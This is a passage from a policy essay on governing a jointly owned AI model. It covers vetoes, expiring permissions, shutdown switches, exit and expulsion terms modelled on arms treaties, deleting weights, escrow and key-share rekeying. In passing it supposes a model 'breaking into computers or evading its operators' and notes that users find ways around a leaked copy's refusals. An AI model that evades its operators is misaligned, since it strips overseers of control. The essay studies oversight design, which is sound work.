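| Continued use, through a permission that expires | The model stops | Well, if the hardware resists its owner |

A veto on a model's first release errs on the side of caution. Nobody depends on the model yet, so a mistaken refusal delays the partners and costs them money but doesn't disrupt services such as hospitals. The partners can also use the veto before they do anything they can't undo, such as publishing the weights. But delay is harmful if the model could find new drugs, and a government could misuse the veto to extract an unrelated concession. The partners also need to define release broadly enough to cover internal use by the host's own agencies. Otherwise, those agencies could use the model during a dispute, and the veto would mostly restrain the other partners.

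**Each new use.** Some partners might consent to a release only if they keep a say over military use, much as Britain did over the atomic bomb in the 1943 Quebec Agreement. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for vetoes on the later use and transfer of AI research. These would be held by research institutions and communities at risk from military AI, rather than by states. The conditions that trigger a veto would be set in advance, and there would be a right of appeal. They argue that ethics reviews accomplish little when nobody has the authority to refuse. But their mathematical model assumes that a binding veto is perfectly enforceable, so it can't help partners who doubt that a veto can be enforced.

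A veto would often be hard to enforce, because a new use can look like an old one. A navy that has permission to analyse malicious software could use the same requests to prepare an attack, and the partners would have to read its secret work to know. They could enforce a veto on a use that needs its own version of the model, or its own servers, by withholding the key for that version. For most other uses, they would rely on a promise and occasional audits. Requiring approval for every new use would also overwhelm them, so it would make more sense to require it only for a few categories, such as choosing targets or running nuclear command systems.

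**Continued use.** Some faults appear only after release, when millions of people have tried things that the testers didn't think of. A veto that ended at release would be useless against these faults, but one that continued would make each country dependent on its partners. Suppose Poland uses the joint model to coordinate its air defences and two distant partners want it to accept a ceasefire. If they can switch the model off, they have more power over Poland than a supplier of spare parts would, since an aircraft can fly for a while without new parts. An enemy could also try to frighten or hack those two partners instead of attacking Poland. A country that expected this would be foolish to connect its air defences to the model, so the switch could make the model less useful even if nobody ever used the switch.

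The partners could reduce that risk by linking the size of the shutdown to the reason for it. If the model were breaking into computers or evading its operators, two founders could stop every copy the switch reached. If they only objected to how a partner was using it, they could block new uses but would need a larger vote to interrupt existing ones. Governments would argue about which case applied, and a founder might exaggerate a safety worry for political reasons. A full shutdown should therefore expire within a few days unless more founders confirm it.

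If the model runs on a permission that expires, it stops unless the partners renew it, so they don't have to reach a switch that the host might have disconnected. But a cut undersea cable could also stop the model by blocking the renewal. The length of the permission is a compromise. A one-day permission soon cuts off a host that breaks the agreement, but also a loyal partner whose communications fail during a war. Extending it to a month gives that partner time to repair its connections or switch to a substitute, but also gives the host a month to do whatever the others were trying to prevent.

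## What happens when a partner leaves or is expelled?

The other partners effectively expel a country if they refuse to renew its permission to run the joint model. A country might also choose to leave because it lost an important vote, elected a new government or built a better model at home. The rules for voluntary exit in arms agreements deal fairly well with debts and secrets, but the agreements offer much less to a partner that the others want to remove.

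### Three exit clauses

| Agreement | Notice | What the leaver owes | Shared information and rights of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-35 production memorandum (2006) | 90 days | A fair share of costs, with no penalty | The Pentagon's usual wording lets a leaver keep what it has received, under the original limits |
| GCAP fighter treaty (2023) | Consultation, then 12 months | Its commitments up to the day it leaves, plus unsettled costs and legal claims | Secrecy duties continue, but the withdrawal articles don't mention rights to use the technology |
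| AUKUS naval reactor treaty (2024) | One year | Australia remains responsible for nuclear waste and for certain nuclear claims | The other countries can demand that it return or destroy what they supplied, but licences to inventions continue |

Williams (2012), who signed Canada's agreement for the previous phase of the programme, calls the memorandum's exit terms "very charitable" in *Canada, Democracy and the F-35*. The book reproduces the limits on each partner's contribution to $21.9 billion of shared costs, including $551 million for Canada and $690 million for Turkey. In October 2010 testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, a Canadian defence official warned that Canada would have to negotiate a considerable payment if it left, because the other partners had built their plans around Canadian money. Both could be right, since even a fair share of $551 million would be a large sum.

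GCAP's treaty leaves more to later negotiation. In the text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a separate arrangement defines what a departing country owes and can change the 12-month period. The withdrawal articles don't settle whether that country could take designs its engineers had worked on and use them in its own fighter. French fears about this contributed to FCAS's collapse.

The AUKUS treaty allows Britain and the United States to supply reactors for Australia's planned submarines. It has been in force since January 17, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), and runs until the end of 2075. Under the treaty's text (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Agreement among the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 2024), any of the three countries can "terminate this Agreement", which seems to end it for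 all of them. A side understanding on equipment standards (Australian Submarine Agency, 2024) instead lets one government leave while the other two continue.

If a country ends the treaty or seriously breaks it, the others can each require that whatever they supplied be returned or destroyed. A country that ends the treaty doesn't get this right, so the United States couldn't end it and then use this clause to reclaim its reactors from Australia. Read literally, though, the clause would let Britain reclaim the reactors it had supplied in that case, even if Australia had done nothing wrong. Another clause lets both suppliers take back reactors and fuel if Australia breaks its non-proliferation commitments. Neither clause mentions a refund, although Australia would have bought the equipment.

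The treaty's terms for inventions are more generous. If Australian engineers invent something using American information, the United States owns it, but Australia keeps a permanent, free licence for government use, even after the treaty ends. Partners in a joint model could use the same terms for national adaptations, but they would also need to include access to the base model, because the adaptations are useless without it.

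### Horizon and MEADS

Britain, France and Italy set out in the early 1990s to design a common air-defence frigate called Horizon. They agreed on its missiles but not on the ship. Britain wanted a radar that could protect a fleet over a wide area, while France mainly wanted an escort for its aircraft carrier, and the companies couldn't agree on who would be in charge. Britain withdrew in April 1999 but stayed in the missile programme. It chose a British radar and built its own ship, the Type 45 destroyer. France and Italy carried on and built two Horizons each.

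Leaving Horizon gave Britain the ship it wanted, but late and over budget. In 2009 the National Audit Office expected six Type 45s, half the twelve the navy had originally wanted, to cost £6.46 billion, about £1.5 billion more than the government had first approved. The first ship was more than two years late. Some of these problems would probably have occurred even if Britain had stayed.

Britain could leave the ship project and keep the missiles because the partners had organised the two as separate projects. A country could similarly leave a model's joint post-training and stay in the shared pre-training if the founding agreement kept the two separate.

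The United States found it harder to leave MEADS, a mobile air-defence system that it was developing with Germany and Italy. It was paying 58% of the cost. In February 2011 the Pentagon decided not to buy the system, but it still owed about $800 million for development. It calculated that leaving immediately would cost roughly as much in cancellation charges, so it kept paying. Many members of Congress objected to funding a weapon that the US Army would never use, but in March 2013 Congress provided a last $381 million. MEADS shot down two targets that November. Germany later tried to turn MEADS into a national system but gave up.

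The cancellation charges kept the largest partner paying for two more years, which a promise alone might not have done. Partners in a joint model would want a similar way to keep whoever supplies most of the computing from leaving early. Suppose a training run is planned to take six months and a country with 20% of the chips leaves halfway through. The others need 3.75 months to finish, so the run takes 6.75 months in total. If the country that leaves has 80% of the chips, the others need another 15 months, and the model may be out of date by then. A duty to complete any run already started would therefore matter much more for the lead partner than for the rest.

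### How the F-35 partners removed Turkey

Turkey joined the F-35 programme in 2002 and planned to buy 100 jets. Its companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. In July 2019 Turkey began to receive Russia's S-400 air-defence system. The Pentagon argued that the S-400 could gather information on how to detect an F-35, and on July 17 the United States suspended Turkey and started to remove it from the programme. Turkish pilots and mechanics training in America had to leave by the end of the month.

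The United States had a weak legal basis for expelling Turkey from the F-35 program. The 2006 memorandum had no procedure for expelling a partner, as Turkey pointed out, and memoranda of this kind normally rule out going to court. The American government relied instead on its own judgment about national security, and Congress passed laws against delivering the jets while Turkey kept the S-400.

A letter to the Dutch parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Behoeftestelling vervanging F-16* (2021), explains that the other partners eventually agreed to withdraw from the memorandum together and sign a new one without Turkey. Their withdrawal left Turkey as the only remaining party to the old memorandum. The new one took effect on October 1, 2021, more than two years after the suspension.

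Turkey said it had paid about $1.4 billion, but no jet ever reached the country. The US Air Force agreed to buy eight aircraft originally meant for Turkey, and the Pentagon expected Turkish companies to lose more than $9 billion in future work. Removing Turkey also cost the other partners money. The Pentagon put the cost of finding new suppliers at $500 million to $600 million, and contractors kept buying Turkish parts into 2022.

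The partners also used the new memorandum to raise their spending limits. The Dutch limit rose from $586 million to $1,428 million for the period to 2052. Very little of that increase was due to Turkey's departure, since Turkey had been responsible for about 3% of the shared costs. The Tweede Kamer letter attributes the increase to estimates that had been growing since 2006.

Turkey's removal shows that a veto over amendments protects a partner less than it seems to. Britain and Japan couldn't remove Italy by amending GCAP's treaty, but both could withdraw with 12 months' notice and sign a new treaty with each other. Whether that worked would depend on who kept the factories, data and staff. In a joint AI programme, the countries with the weights, the main data centre and the post-training team could exclude the others in the same way, and a partner that had contributed mostly money would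 have little to bargain with.

An expulsion clause would protect a partner better than having none, if it required a fair procedure. Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought modelled its draft treaty, had such a clause. Its assembly could treat a member that had broken its obligations as having withdrawn, but only after considering the member's response. A joint programme could add an independent arbitrator and keep the accused country's existing service running until the arbitrator ruled. The rule on continued service would need an exception for a country that was using the model to attack the others.

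### Britain and Galileo

Britain lost its place in Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, by leaving the EU. It had contributed about £1.2 billion, and British companies had built important parts of the satellites. Anyone can use Galileo's ordinary signal, but governments also have an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service, which is meant to keep working when an enemy jams or fakes other signals. EU rules that Britain helped adopt in 2011 let non-members use the encrypted signal only by special agreement. In 2018, more than a year before Britain left, the European Commission was shutting British firms out of security-related work.

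The EU would discuss letting Britain use the signal, but not letting it help design the security or build the sensitive parts. Theresa May, then prime minister, announced at the end of November 2018 that the armed forces would not depend on Galileo on those terms. Her government set aside £92 million to plan a British system, which might have cost £3 billion to £5 billion to build. A later government abandoned the plan in September 2020, and Britain did not recover its contribution to Galileo. Its rights as a member expired at the end of that year.

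Losing access to the encrypted service did Britain little immediate harm, because the service wasn't fully operational and British forces could still use America's GPS. A ministry that had built its services around a joint model might have no such substitute. The EU could also exclude Britain easily, since receivers for the encrypted signal need keys that the EU controls. Partners could just as easily cut off a country that used their model through an interface, but not one that had its own copy.

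### What a leaver keeps

A country can return its chips for inspectors to count, but it can't prove that it has deleted a model. The closest thing to a proof is secure erasure, which the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik published in 2010 for small devices. An inspector fills a machine's entire memory with random data, then checks that the machine still has all of it. If it does, the old contents must be gone, because there was no room left for them. In principle, this could work for a data centre whose drives the inspectors had counted. But it wouldn't reveal a copy on a drive they hadn't counted, and even a trillion-weight model fits on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket.

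Searching for a drive that holds a copy of the weights wouldn't reassure the remaining partners much. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the departing country kept a copy, and that a search would find a hidden copy 30% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 15% (0.14 ÷ 0.94). So the partners should plan as if any country that has held the weights will always have them.

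Even a country that never held the weights leaves with engineers who remember which data helped, which training methods failed and how the team wrote its grading instructions. If it saved a few million of the model's answers, it can use them to train its own model. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office text forbids passing shared information to outsiders even after the treaty ends, and a joint programme could do the same. Such a rule may keep documents from a rival, but it won't stop a government from employing its own citizens on its next model.

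A long notice period makes this worse, because a country that has announced its departure could spend a year copying whatever it can still reach. But a very short one would leave hospitals and ministries without time to find a replacement. The partners could address both problems by continuing service for the full 12 months but ending deliveries of new weights and access to training records on the day notice arrives.

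### Possible terms for a joint model

| Term | Closest precedent | Technical means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The leaver keeps a frozen copy, without new versions | AUKUS licences that outlast the treaty | Available, unless the copy must be impossible to retrain. That would need chips that resist their owner, which don't yet exist. |
| The leaver must keep the agreed safety settings | AUKUS limits on use, and GCAP's secrecy duties | The partners can check a copy at a declared site. Nobody can yet rule out a secret copy elsewhere. |
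| A third party holds a copy in escrow | Escrow for commercial software | Available for storage |
| The leaver pays towards the costs of its exit | MEADS and the F-35 | None needed |
| The others take over its vote and its share of the key | The F-35 memorandum of 2021, for membership but not for keys | Available |

**Frozen copies.** If a departing partner already has the weights, the others lose little by letting it keep them legally, and they could ask for continued inspections in return. But the copy would gradually become less safe, because people would keep finding new ways around its refusals and nobody would be blocking them. The remaining partners would therefore have good reason to keep supplying filter updates for a year or two, even to a country they had quarrelled with. If the departing partner has only used the model through the interface, offering another year of service would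 be better than giving it a copy, which would add one more place from which someone could steal the weights.

**Continued safety duties.** Many of Australia's obligations would outlast the AUKUS treaty, including the ban on enriching the fuel and the duty to accept international inspections. These duties are useful because inspectors can account for uranium, which they can't do for copies of a model. The most demanding exit clause proposed for AI is *Article XV* in a draft treaty published online to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would require a departing state to spend its 12 months' notice helping an international agency certify that the state could not train or deploy dangerous AI after leaving.

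If the departing state already had the weights, the agency would have to control its chips. A trillion-weight model stored at two bytes per weight needs about 25 H100 chips just to fit in memory. But engineers can often compress the weights to half a byte each with a modest loss of quality, and the model would then fit on seven, well below the monitoring threshold of 16 that Scher and colleagues propose. Monitoring at that threshold might stop a departing state from training a new frontier model, but it probably wouldn't stop the state from running the model it already has.

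**Escrow.** Companies that depend on a supplier's software often pay a third party to keep a copy of the source code, which they receive if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Partners could deposit each new version of the model with an agent in a neutral country, along with its filters and the instructions for running it. A partner would get access if the host cut it off without the vote that the agreement requires.

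This would have helped governments in a case like the Mythos cut-off if the deposit worked. The agent would need to load each version onto suitable chips and test it, because otherwise an incomplete deposit might go unnoticed until somebody needed it. The agent would also have to obey the law of its own country, and the deposit would be one more site to guard. The partners could reduce the security risk by splitting the key to the deposit among themselves, but they would then have to ensure that the host and its allies couldn't block a release by withholding their shares.

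Escrow would suit a partner that had been cut off unfairly, but it would be a bad idea for one expelled for removing the model's safeguards. The partners would therefore have to specify in their agreement who decides which case applies.

Exit payments could follow a simple rule modelled on the arms agreements. Say a country promises €500 million over five years and gives a year's notice after two. It has paid €200 million and owes €100 million for the notice year. It also covers any cancellation costs it causes, up to the remaining €200 million of its promise.

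The partners should not add a large penalty for leaving. Threatening to leave is one of the few ways a small country can influence the lead, and a penalty would weaken that threat. A country might also want to leave because it thinks the next model is dangerous, and it shouldn't have to choose between paying a fine and helping to train that model. Its payments for the year of notice could fund evaluations instead of training.

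A departure changes the balance of voting power among the remaining partners. Under Forethought's two-thirds rule, six of the nine founders must support a major decision. If one leaves, two-thirds of eight is 5.33, so a decision still needs six supporters, and any three founders can block it instead of four. If a second leaves, five supporters are enough.

What happens to a departing partner's equity also affects the balance of votes. Suppose that only founders vote and that a founder with 3% of the equity leaves. If the project cancels those shares, the American share of the votes rises from 77.6% to 81.3%. If the smaller founders buy them, the American share stays at 77.6%, so the smaller founders should have the first right to buy.

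The leaver may also hold a share of the key that unlocks the weights. The others can make it useless without changing the key. In the earlier example with three partners, the secret was 5 and their shares were 8, 11 and 14, counting around a clock with 17 positions. Suppose partner 3 leaves. The other two pick a random line that starts at zero, such as 4x, and add it to their shares:

| Partner | Old share | Added | New share |
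| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 | 2 (19 − 17) |

Their new shares still lead back to 5. Going from 12 to 2 on this clock is a rise of 7, and 12 − 7 = 5. But if partner 3 combines partner 1's new share with its own old one, the line rises from 12 to 14 over two steps, or 1 per step, and leads back to 11 instead of 5.

This works only if the remaining partners destroy their old shares, and it does not protect against a former partner that copied the whole key while it was a member. The partners should therefore encrypt every later version of the model with a new key.
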